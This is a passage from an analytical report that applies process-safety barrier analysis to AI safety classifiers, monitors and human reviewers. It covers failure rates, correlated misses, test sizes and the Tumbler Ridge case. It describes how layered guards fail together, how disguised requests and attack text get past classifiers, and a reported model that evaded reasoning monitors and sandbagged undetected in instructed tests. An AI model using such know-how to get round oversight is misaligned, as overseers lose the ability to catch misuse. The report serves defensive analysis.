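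Some classifiers, such as the probe in Anthropic's 2026 classifier system, depend on the model more directly because they use the numbers it computes internally. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple toxicity classifier on such numbers, then altered the numbers slightly to imitate a model update. The classifier ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one about 85% of the time before the change and 50% of the time after it, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it was highly confident in 72% of its mistakes, so an engineer monitoring confidence could easily have missed the drop in performance.

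This result needs some caution because Sahoo and colleagues simulated the drift rather than testing real updates. They describe the disturbance as a rotation of about one degree, but in the version with random noise, their formula adds noise separately to each of about 900 numbers, which would rotate the vector they form by about 30 degrees. A real update might do more or less damage than this simulation. Their advice to retrain such a classifier with every model update still seems sensible, because there is no particular reason to expect a classifier that reads one model's internal numbers to work on another's.

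OpenAI reported a related problem when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Like many recent models, Astra writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI uses monitors that check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's more detailed report, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

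Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to. In those tests, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. The overall risk may have fallen, but the monitor deserves less credit as a barrier than it did with the older model. A plant would face the same problem if it filled a tank with a denser liquid but kept a pressure-based level gauge calibrated for gasoline.

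In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI counts this as an improvement, and it may well be one. But when a model has also become harder to monitor, an auditor cannot tell from the drop in flags alone whether the model misbehaved less or the monitor missed more.

### How many test items are enough

A technician can confirm that the valve works by closing it once, but the classifier's performance standard concerns a rate, so one correct decision is very little evidence that the classifier meets it. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance that the classifier catches all of *n* randomly chosen prohibited items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, the company needs the classifier to catch every item in a sample large enough to bring this chance below 5%. For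 a 5% miss rate, 59 items are just enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8%.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Items needed with no misses | Items needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The number with no misses is roughly 3 divided by the miss rate.

A classifier that only just meets its requirement will nearly always fail such a test. Even one with a true miss rate of 2%, far below the permitted maximum, has only a 30% chance of catching all 59. A larger test that allows some misses is fairer. If the output classifier misses 15 of 300 prohibited answers, the best estimate of its miss rate is 5%, but at 95% confidence the company can only claim a rate below about 7.6%. It can then claim a risk reduction factor of about 13, rather than 20.

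All of this assumes that the test items are random draws from real demands. Writing 299 versions of one question is more like testing a single item 299 times, because a classifier that catches one version will probably catch most of the others. Testing with plain requests also doesn't show how the classifier handles disguised ones, or attackers who keep trying until something works.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives an example of how easy test items could mislead. Some companies use a reasoning model as a monitor and limit its reply length to save money. If the model reaches the limit before giving a verdict, the reply is empty, and the software may record a default score as if the monitor had worked. OpenAI's o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens to return a valid score for half of the harmless inputs, but about 117 for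 half of the harmful inputs with attack text attached. With a limit of 80, a company that tested o3 on harmless messages would find that it usually worked, even though it failed on most of the attacks. The harmful inputs also differed in length, so Leong cannot tell which feature made them harder to score.

### Why random audits find nothing

On the chat service, reviewers who read a random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages are unlikely to find any that the input classifier missed. The classifier leaves about 10 million messages a day unflagged, and 5 of them are prohibited, so the sample has only a 0.5% chance of containing at least one.

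The company would need to sample about 6 million messages to have a 95% chance of including at least one miss. Reading them at two minutes each would take 200,000 hours, and the reviewers would still overlook some of the misses.

A clean sample would therefore be almost no evidence that the classifier works. If the classifier failed completely and let all 100 prohibited messages through, only one message in 100,000 would be a miss. A random sample of 10,000 messages would still contain no misses about 90% of the time, and daily audits could come back clean for a week.

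Watching the scores takes less work, because software can do it without knowing which messages are harmful. Leong built an alarm that compares recent scores with an earlier reference set. It detected 86.8% of the changes he made. When it looked at the latest 100 messages, detection took about 40 messages on average. But the reference messages were harmless and the changed traffic was mostly harmful prompts, so the alarm was detecting a new mix of messages, not a loss of accuracy. Five extra misses among 10 million messages would hardly move the scores. False alarms also became 5.4 times as common on varied traffic until Leong recalibrated the alarm. It may still be useful for noticing large changes in what users send.

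### Tests that can find misses

Prohibited messages are rare, so engineers can add known prohibited items to the live traffic, from accounts that look ordinary, and count how many the barrier stops. These seeded items test the blocking code and the connections as well as the classifier. For the output classifier, the engineers have to insert prepared answers after the chat model, since the model would refuse to write many of them. They also have to make sure any item the barrier misses goes to a test account and not to a real user.

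With 100 seeded items a day, the company has 300 in three days. It should see about 15 misses if the miss rate is still 5% and about 30 if it has doubled, a difference large enough to notice.

A company can detect changes in the software by reusing a fixed set of seeded items, because the scores should stay the same from one month to the next. The fixed set doesn't include new slang or new disguises, so the company also needs fresh items from recent attacks. Both sets have to stay out of the training data, or the classifier will do better on the test than on real messages.

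Reviewers can also sample by score, reading more of the messages that scored close to the threshold. Suppose 3 of the 5 daily misses are among the 10,000 unflagged messages with the highest scores. Reading all 10,000 would turn up nearly 3 misses, while a random sample of the same size would almost always find none. If reviewers read only one in ten of these messages, each miss they find stands for about ten. Reviewers don't read the lower-scoring messages that contain the other two misses, so the result is a minimum, not an estimate of the total.

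A second classifier can help find some of those. In one of Leong's experiments, 49 prompts with specially computed attack text fooled the main classifier. A second classifier, which the attack had not targeted, flagged 37 of them. Reviewers could read the messages on which two classifiers disagree, but in this experiment they would have missed the 12 prompts that fooled both.

The company knows when it is about to replace the chat model, rewrite the policy or move the threshold, so it can run the fixed set before the change reaches users instead of waiting for a scheduled test. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing and also ran new automated attacks. The old jailbreaks can show whether an earlier weakness has returned, but finding weaknesses specific to the new model requires new attacks. Regular tests are still necessary because users' behaviour can change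 without warning.

Engineers cannot trace any of these results to a cause without good logs. For each decision, the software should record the score, the threshold, the action and the versions of the classifier, chat model, system prompt and policy. If misses rise in June, an engineer can see whether somebody raised the threshold in May to reduce complaints, an error much like the wrongly set switch at Buncefield. The log should also distinguish a missing score from a low one, so that a message is not treated as harmless because the classifier returned an empty reply.

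British offshore rules require an independent and competent person to verify safety-critical equipment, but this does not guarantee a useful audit. After a review between 2004 and 2007, the British regulator concluded that verification was not delivering the expected benefits. Richardson and Bowker later found sites where the verifier's checks were unrelated to the performance requirements. On the chat service, an outside auditor could avoid this by choosing some of the seeded answers and keeping them secret from the engineers who train the classifier.

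## Independence: whether several AI safeguards count as several barriers

The chat service has an input classifier and an output classifier, and each misses 5% of the prohibited items it checks. An analyst who draws them as two barriers will multiply the miss rates to get 0.25%, a risk reduction factor of 400. If they miss mostly the same items, they are effectively one barrier, and the factor may be little better than 20. Testing each classifier alone can't show how much their misses overlap.

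The CCPS criterion requires a barrier to be independent of the threat as well as of the other barriers on the same path.

### When the threat disables the barrier

Suppose a power cut stops the cooling pump in a plant, and the backup pump runs on the same power supply. The power cut is then both the threat and the reason the barrier fails. The backup would work if the main pump broke down mechanically, so an analyst has to check independence for each threat line.

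Reading the user's message doesn't by itself make a classifier dependent on the threat, just as touching gasoline doesn't by itself make the float in a gasoline tank dependent. The float becomes dependent only if the liquid can jam it. A prohibited message can similarly make a classifier fail, because the user chooses the words. If a user gets the chat model to answer by disguising a request as a story, the same disguise may work on a classifier that is also a language model, even if the user doesn't know the classifier exists.

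The same problem affects AI agents, which can delete files or change settings on a user's behalf. Developers often use other language models to check each action before it runs. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, points out that an attacker who controls the text of the proposed action can use it to attack these models. Rules that search the text for forbidden patterns are harder to attack this way, but an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none.

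Even harmless text can weaken a guard. Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the prompt to help the model answer. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding harmless Wikipedia articles pushed guard models' verdicts towards "safe". This reduced false alarms on safe questions but also led the guards to miss unsafe content. A company could show the guard only the user's question, but the guard would then not see any instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document.

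A guard is less exposed if it relies on information that the message can't change. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that a robot guardrail's effectiveness depends on how independent its safety signal is from the model it monitors. A laser scanner that stops a robot arm when somebody comes close works even if the model has badly misunderstood the scene. The chat service could similarly check whether a user has a verified identity, which the wording of a message can't change.

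The company can also measure the dependence. If the output classifier misses 3% of answers to plain requests but 20% of answers to requests that have got past the model's refusal, the threat is partly disabling the barrier, and the bow-tie should use the 20% miss rate.

### What AI safeguards share

Two barriers on the same path fail together if a single fault can reach both of them. AI safeguards often have a lot in common:

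| Shared element | A fault that could reach both safeguards |
|---|---|
| Base model | Both misread the same disguise |
| Training data | Neither has seen requests written as poems |
| Written definition of harm | The policy omits a dangerous chemical, so both allow questions about it |
| Infrastructure | An overloaded server makes both time out and fail open |
| Supplier | One update changes both overnight |

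The clearest case of safeguards that are not independent is a model that checks its own answers, which worries McDermid and colleagues at York. If a company has its chat model do this under a different system prompt, the prompt changes what the model is asked but not its weights or any blind spots in them.

Even safeguards with quite different designs may depend on the same model they protect. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, describe filters that use the guarded model's probabilities, internal numbers or responses. An input that disturbs the model's normal safe behaviour could therefore mislead several of these filters at once, though Alotaibi and Ahmed treat this as a possibility to test.

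A shared definition of harm is easy to overlook because it can also affect the tests. If the policy omits a chemical, the people who write the test items will probably leave it out too. Both classifiers can then pass every test and still allow dangerous questions about that chemical.

Shared infrastructure matters less if both safeguards fail closed. Supplier problems can be harder to notice. While collecting data, Yang requested one version of a model but received another in 50 of 112 batches. For 36 of those batches, the only trace of the switch was the field recording which model answered each call. A similar switch by its supplier could leave a company with the same model in both positions when it believed it had two different guards.

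### The arithmetic of a shared cause

The case for layers rests on multiplication. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers but nobody says what a layer is worth, and adds that the calculation can be corrected where independence fails. Reliability engineers commonly make the correction with a beta factor, β, which is the share of each barrier's failures that have a common cause. For two filters with the same miss rate *p*:

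joint miss rate = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

The first term covers items that both filters miss for a shared reason, and the second covers items that each filter happens to miss for a separate reason.

If two filters each miss 5% of what they should catch, and a fifth of each filter's misses have a shared cause, together they miss 0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)² = 0.0116, or 1.16%. The shared cause accounts for 1 percentage point of this.

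| Share of misses with a common cause | Joint miss rate | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 400 |
| One fifth | 1.16% | 86 |
| Half | 2.56% | 39 |
| All | 5% | 20 |

If the chat model answered all 100 prohibited requests it received each day, filters that missed independently of each other would let one through every four days. If the filters shared a fifth of their misses, they would let through more than one a day.

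Adding more filters of the same kind doesn't solve this. A third filter with the same weakness lowers the joint miss rate only from 1.16% to about 1.01%. The shared misses alone keep the rate at or above 1%, so the risk reduction factor can't exceed 100, however many such filters the company adds.

Alotaibi and Ahmed use a different formula for the same problem, based on the correlation ρ between the two filters' misses:

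joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two safeguards each miss 5% of cases, a correlation of only 0.19 between their misses, which would count as weak in many fields, gives the same 1.16% joint miss rate. That is more than four times the rate expected if the misses were independent.

### Measured overlap

Language models make similar mistakes even on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that two models had both answered wrongly. The two gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on one public leaderboard and 60% on another, at least about double the baseline rates. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, so two very good guards may share a larger proportion of their errors than two weaker ones.

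In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Safety filters usually avoid this problem with voting because a single flag is enough to block a message. But false alarms then add up, so two classifiers that each flag 0.1% of harmless messages could together flag up to 20,000 a day on the chat service, compared with 10,000 for one classifier.

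The useful measure for guards is the joint miss rate, which is how often two guards allow the same harmful message. Neither result gives this rate. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, whereas a guard can be wrong about a harmful message only by allowing it.

Yang tested how often guards missed the same harmful actions. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which the guards should have blocked. The guards were four language models acting as judges and a layer of 174 fixed rules that searched for patterns in the text. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the harmful actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. The rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

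One judge alone has a risk reduction factor of about 9.5. Adding the other judge raises the factor to about 19, and adding the rules to the first judge instead raises it to 80, although the rules are less accurate than the judge they replace. Yang also expresses the results as a number of equivalent independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

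This comes to about 1.3 layers for the two judges (ln 0.052 / ln 0.105) and about 2.1 for the rules and the judge.

Using a second judge from a different supplier made little difference. When one was tested on two of the three sets of actions, the pairs it formed were equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.43 layers. Improving one guard's score doesn't necessarily help either. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed.

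The beta-factor formula gives the two judges' joint miss rate of 5.2% if a little under half of each judge's misses have a shared cause. The earlier example assumed one fifth, which may therefore be optimistic for two language models. At the judges' level of overlap, the chat service's two classifiers would have a joint miss rate of about 2.4%, which is a risk reduction factor of about 42.

"Cause" here includes the difficulty of the item itself, because some harmful actions may be hard for any judge to recognise. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method. The risk is the same whatever the reason both judges miss an item, but the remedy differs, because replacing one judge with a similar model won't make a difficult item easier to recognise.

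Yang's results for the rules also need caution because the study had no attackers who adapted to the guards, and its samples were too small to establish that the rules and judges were independent. The rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions on cloud and software configuration, which they were not written to cover, so they would be a weak barrier there even if their errors were independent of the judges' errors.

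Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers who adapted. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and used software to search for wordings that would get harmful answers. One safeguard, a separate guard model, provided nearly all the protection, so they also tested the other six without it. Attacks succeeded 65% of the time against the strongest of the six and 57% of the time against all six together. Based on the separate tests, the expected rate against all six together was 47%, the share of harmful requests on which every one of them had failed. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

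Weak filters explain part of this. Attacks on the model with no safeguards succeeded 74% of the time, and five of the six filters hardly changed that figure. Multiplying the six separate success rates would still predict only 14%, because it counts the model's own resistance to the attack six times, once for each filter.

The failures of any two of the six safeguards had a correlation between 0.49 and 0.65. But two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore could not attribute the shared failures to the safeguards' designs.

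### The Swiss cheese argument

The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an international expert review, gives a more optimistic view of imperfect layers. It uses the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason made popular in accident research. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. The report states that every current technique has flaws but that layering them "can offer much stronger protection".

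Even when two safeguards share some weaknesses, the second reduces the risk whenever it blocks something the first let through, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out. In Yang's tests, one judge missed 59 harmful actions and the other caught 30 of them. If the judges' errors were independent, the second would have caught about 53, but a company would still benefit from stopping those 30.

Combining different kinds of safeguard may help more. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, suggest using several "heterogeneous" filters, borrowing the idea of layered defence from older engineering fields. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) offers some experimental support. It combined filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when it begins to produce such material. The combination was better than data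 filtering alone at resisting attacks that put worked examples in the prompt. But both methods change the model itself, so the result doesn't show that two filters around a model would work equally well together.

The protection gained by combining safeguards depends on how correlated their failures are. Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* with ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures were independent, all ten techniques would fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together one time in ten, so nine of them would add nothing. Dung and Mai also compare seven AI safety techniques and tentatively conclude that they share many weaknesses. The comparison is theoretical and does not use measured failure rates.

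Dung and Mai still prefer several layers to one, and the Swiss cheese model does not require the holes to be in random places. Both views support adding a layer if it catches what the others miss. They differ mainly in emphasis, and in practice they disagree about how much credit to give a layer before anyone has measured how far its misses overlap with those of the others. The cheese diagram is a reasonable argument for installing a second classifier, but it does not justify multiplying the miss rates. It also leaves out the attacker, who can search for a place where the holes line up.

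### One barrier or two?

Taken literally, the CCPS criterion would leave very few separate barriers on any diagram, because most barriers on a site have something in common. Johnson and colleagues accept separate instruments as sufficient in their pressure-vessel example. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly recommends that layers of AI safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or learned component does not defeat them all.

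An analyst could apply this standard by drawing two safeguards as two barriers only if both of these conditions hold:

- The analyst has looked for a fault or disguise that would get a harmful item past both safeguards, starting with the shared elements in the table above, and has found no credible one.
- Among the harmful items that one safeguard misses, the other's miss rate is about the same as it is for harmful items in general.

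If either condition fails, the two safeguards are elements of a single barrier and belong in one box, with a miss rate measured for the two together. If nobody has measured that combined rate, the cautious choice is to credit only the better safeguard.

Checking the second condition requires a fairly large test. With 2,000 prohibited requests, the chat service's input classifier should miss about 100. If the output classifier is independent, it will miss about 5 of the answers to those 100 requests. If a fifth of the misses have a shared cause, the output classifier will miss about 23, which is easy to distinguish from 5. The test should include attacks on both classifiers together, because Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show that testing classifiers separately can make a combination look safer than it is.

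By this test, an input classifier and an output classifier built on the same base model and trained from the same policy count as one barrier until the company has evidence that they are independent. The same applies to the probe and the larger classifier in Anthropic's 2026 system, which combines their scores into a single decision. A reviewer who sees only the conversations a classifier flags is also part of the same barrier as that classifier.

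It is more reasonable to count fixed rules and a learned classifier as two barriers, at least on a threat line where an AI agent proposes a destructive command by mistake. Where the threat is an attacker who can study the rules and rewrite the command, Yang's figures don't justify separate credit. On the chat service, an identity check and a classifier could be two barriers if only verified chemists can use the model that can explain how to make the weapon. An unverified user who rewords a request may get it past the classifier but still won't pass the identity check.

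## Human review that depends on a classifier

On the chat service, reviewers read only the conversations that a classifier has flagged. The input classifier misses 5% of prohibited messages, and the reviewer misses 10% of those that reach review. An analyst who still drew the two as separate barriers would multiply 0.05 by 0.10 and conclude that only 0.5% of prohibited messages get through, a risk reduction factor of 200.

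That would be right if reviewers also read the five prohibited messages a day that the classifier misses, but nobody sends them those five. The service stops a message only if the classifier flags it and a reviewer then recognises it, so:

combined miss rate = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%

Out of 100 prohibited messages, 14.5 get through on average, which gives a risk reduction factor of about 7. Engineers would say that the classifier and the reviewers are in series, because the arrangement fails if either of them fails. Even if the reviewers were perfect, the 5% of prohibited messages that the classifier misses would get through.

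A factor of 7 is also worse than the factor of 20 that the classifier would achieve by blocking everything it flags. The reviewers' mistakes let through another 9.5 harmful messages a day, whether the service waits for a reviewer before blocking or blocks at once and lets a reviewer release the message. In return, the service can answer about 10,000 harmless messages a day that the classifier would have blocked. That may well be worthwhile, but it benefits users rather than reducing risk. The company could keep the factor of 20 by letting the classifier's blocks stand and asking reviewers to decide only what to do about the account.

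### Ten thousand alerts a day

The classifier sends reviewers 95 genuine alerts a day among about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged items are genuine. At two minutes each, reviewing a day's alerts takes about 336 hours, which requires 42 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Each reviewer reads 240 items in a shift, of which two or three are genuine.

A reviewer who dismissed every item without reading it would be right 99% of the time, so a company that grades its reviewers by overall accuracy would learn almost nothing about whether they catch prohibited requests.

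If the company employs only 30 reviewers, they have about 85 seconds for each item. If they still take two minutes per item, the backlog grows by about 2,900 items a day, and after a week a new alert waits nearly three days. Reviewing the highest-scoring items first helps with the obvious cases, but it leaves the well-disguised ones until last.

Lowering the classifier's threshold makes the review queue longer. In the earlier example, a lower threshold cut the classifier's misses to 2% but raised the false alarms to about 100,000 a day. If reviewers stayed as careful, the combined miss rate would fall from 14.5% to 11.8%, but the company would need about 417 reviewers to keep up. If it instead hurried its existing reviewers until they missed more than about 13% of genuine alerts, more prohibited messages would get through than before.

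### Attention and trust in the score

Experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. The proportion of genuine alerts in the chat service's queue is also close to one in a hundred. If its reviewers also missed 30%, the combined miss rate would be 33.5% and the risk reduction factor about 3.

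Reading a conversation is a different task from scanning a picture, and psychologists disagree about why people are more likely to miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their last answer and found that the effect largely disappeared, which suggests that many misses were hasty key presses. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, found that the effect persisted with harder images. An "undo" button would be an easy improvement for reviewers, but it probably wouldn't prevent all such misses.

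Weapons are rare in airport baggage, so airports insert images of them into the X-ray pictures that screeners check. The chat company could similarly add 400 known prohibited conversations a day to the review queue. Prohibited conversations would rise from about 1% of the queue to nearly 5%, and the company could measure how many its reviewers miss. The extra reading would take about 13 hours a day.

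People also come to rely on software to direct their attention, a tendency called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. All the students could see the gauges plainly, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid on the same events.

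On the chat service, this bias could make people rely too heavily on the absence of a flag, even as they learn from thousands of false alarms to take the flags less seriously than they should. Showing reviewers the score may add to the problem. Suppose they miss 5% of the 76 genuine alerts with high scores and 30% of the 19 that only just passed the threshold. Their average miss rate is still 10%, but it will rise as more users learn to disguise their requests, because disguised requests tend to score lower. The company could hide the score until the reviewer has decided, but would still need it to order the queue.

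In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) list the emotional toll on reviewers and the growing volume of material among the longstanding problems of child-safety work. Both are degradation factors for human review.

### When an operator's response earns credit

Ringstad and colleagues criticise AI risk management for relying too much on people as "the ultimate barrier". They argue that it tends to assume human oversight is possible and feasible. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work at Norway's offshore safety regulator, have met the same assumption in practice. They report that many experts and leaders call their AI systems safe because people will always be in the loop to notice problems and step in. They also found that companies had not sufficiently assessed workload or how much operators would over-trust or under-trust the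 system. User representatives sometimes joined projects late or focused on normal operation rather than on how the system would perform as a barrier in an accident. These observations come from audits and meetings, and Lootz and colleagues do not count how many companies they apply to.

Process safety does credit people, but on conditions. Analysts commonly give an operator's response to an alarm a risk reduction factor of no more than 10, and only if it meets requirements like these:

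| Requirement | Operator of a gasoline tank | Reviewer on the chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signal | An alarm that names the tank and means one thing | One flag among about 10,000 a day, nearly all false |
| Enough time | The operator can stop the flow before the tank overflows | The service holds the answer until the reviewer decides |
| Trained action | Close a particular valve, as practised | Withhold the answer under a written rule |
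| Independent alarm | Its gauge is separate from the one that controls filling | The flag comes from a classifier that the user's wording can fool |

Time is the easiest of these to check. If the gasoline rises 2 cm a minute and the alarm sounds 40 cm below the rim, the operator has 20 minutes. An operator who needs 5 minutes to understand the alarm and 10 to reach the valve can earn credit, but even a competent operator cannot if those steps take 25 minutes.

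The signal requirement is harder to meet. The alarm-management standard ISA-18.2 suggests an average of about six alarms an hour for one plant operator, and the chat service sends each reviewer 30. The comparison is a little unfair because plant operators, unlike reviewers, have other work to do. But if 99% of a plant's alarms were false, its engineers would repair the alarm before claiming credit for the operator's response.

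Without an independent alarm, an operator may never know there is a problem, because an alarm that relies on the same gauge as the operator won't sound if that gauge sticks. Reviewers who see only the messages a classifier flags have the same problem, because a message disguised well enough to get past the classifier never reaches them.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

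O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that people then reviewed it. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing anonymous sources, that she had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police (relayed in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*). Some employees urged the company to call, but its leaders decided against it (same report, relayed in Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*).

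OpenAI's rule for telling the police required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company decided that the account did not meet it. In a statement quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI said that it avoids over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns. This worry is reasonable if most flags are false. However, McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that the people suing OpenAI claim two employees who reviewed the account believed its user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

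If that claim is right, the review failed because reviewers who recognised the danger were overruled later in the process, not because somebody was tired or the queue was long. Every approval is another element in series. If managers on the chat service turned down one in five correct recommendations, the share of prohibited messages stopped would fall from 85.5% to 68.4%.

Plants set a tank's alarm well below the rim so that the operator has time to respond. A rule that allows a call to the police only when violence is "imminent" leaves little time to respond. OpenAI turned out to have eight months in this case, though nobody there could have known it.

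OpenAI did ban Van Rootselaar, who got around the ban with a second account. O'Leary writes that OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, but discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. She does not say whether the automated system ever flagged anything on the second account, so it is unclear whether detection failed there as well.

It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A report from OpenAI might have changed how they judged the risk, or it might have led only to another visit.

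### What OpenAI changed

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack to meet them. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems.

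OpenAI had begun revising the criteria "several months ago", but it did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. If the looser criteria were already in force before 10 February, applying them to accounts banned under the old ones might have brought this case up again in time. A plant that changes an alarm limit would normally check how the new limit affects equipment already in service, and a company that changes its referral rule could likewise review its old decisions.

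OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the same sequence as before, in which automated systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff assess it in context, and the more serious cases are investigated further. The new criteria can therefore improve the decision, but they don't help with a conversation that the software never flags.

In October, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the figure is the company's own and is not broken down. An auditor would also need to know how many cases reviewers considered, how many referrals the police found useful and how many dangerous users the company failed to refer.

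Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this account. Canada's AI safety institute gained access to OpenAI's protocols in April and began work on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI is challenging in court an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents. OpenAI has also asked a US judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting, arguing it had no duty to warn the police. On 3 December, the judge ordered that most of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT go into the public court file, except for passages such as instructions for making weapons, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The conversations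 should show how clear a signal the reviewers received.

### Other routes to a reviewer

User reports can bring reviewers content that the classifier missed. Kelley and colleagues describe them as a common defence against online hate and harassment, alongside classifiers. Reports work best where someone other than the offender sees the content. On a private chat service, usually only the person who asks for weapon instructions sees the request. Reports can also arrive too late, as they did for the 2019 Christchurch livestream.

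Any route to human review can overwhelm the reviewers. In 2023, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material received more than a million reports in one day because of one viral meme. Kelley and colleagues note that the load was manageable only because software grouped the reports automatically. A million different images would be harder to group than copies of one meme. Reviewers who read one item from each group also depend on the grouping software, so if the software puts a new image in the wrong group, nobody may look at that image.

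Random samples of unflagged conversations don't depend on the classifier, but they would almost never contain a prohibited message on the chat service. Sampling makes more sense for common harms. If one unflagged post in a thousand were abusive, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten abusive posts.

In a blind second reading, another reviewer reads each flagged conversation without seeing the score or the first reviewer's decision. If either reviewer can stop the message and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1% of genuine alerts, and the combined miss rate falls from 14.5% to about 6%. If half of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as a vague policy, the combined rate falls only to about 10%. Two reviewers who follow the same policy and had the same training may well share that many misses. The company pays for twice as much reading either way, because it can't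 limit the second reading to doubtful cases without first deciding which ones are doubtful.

*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted a similar review after the shooting. OpenAI would look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police. This second reading would not be blind if the staff could see the earlier decisions. The government and OpenAI also reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa. Outside experts would not share the company's interest in avoiding complaints from its users, and they might have decided differently about Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, but they could have reviewed it only because the software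 had flagged it.

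## What safety regulators and standards say about AI in safety functions

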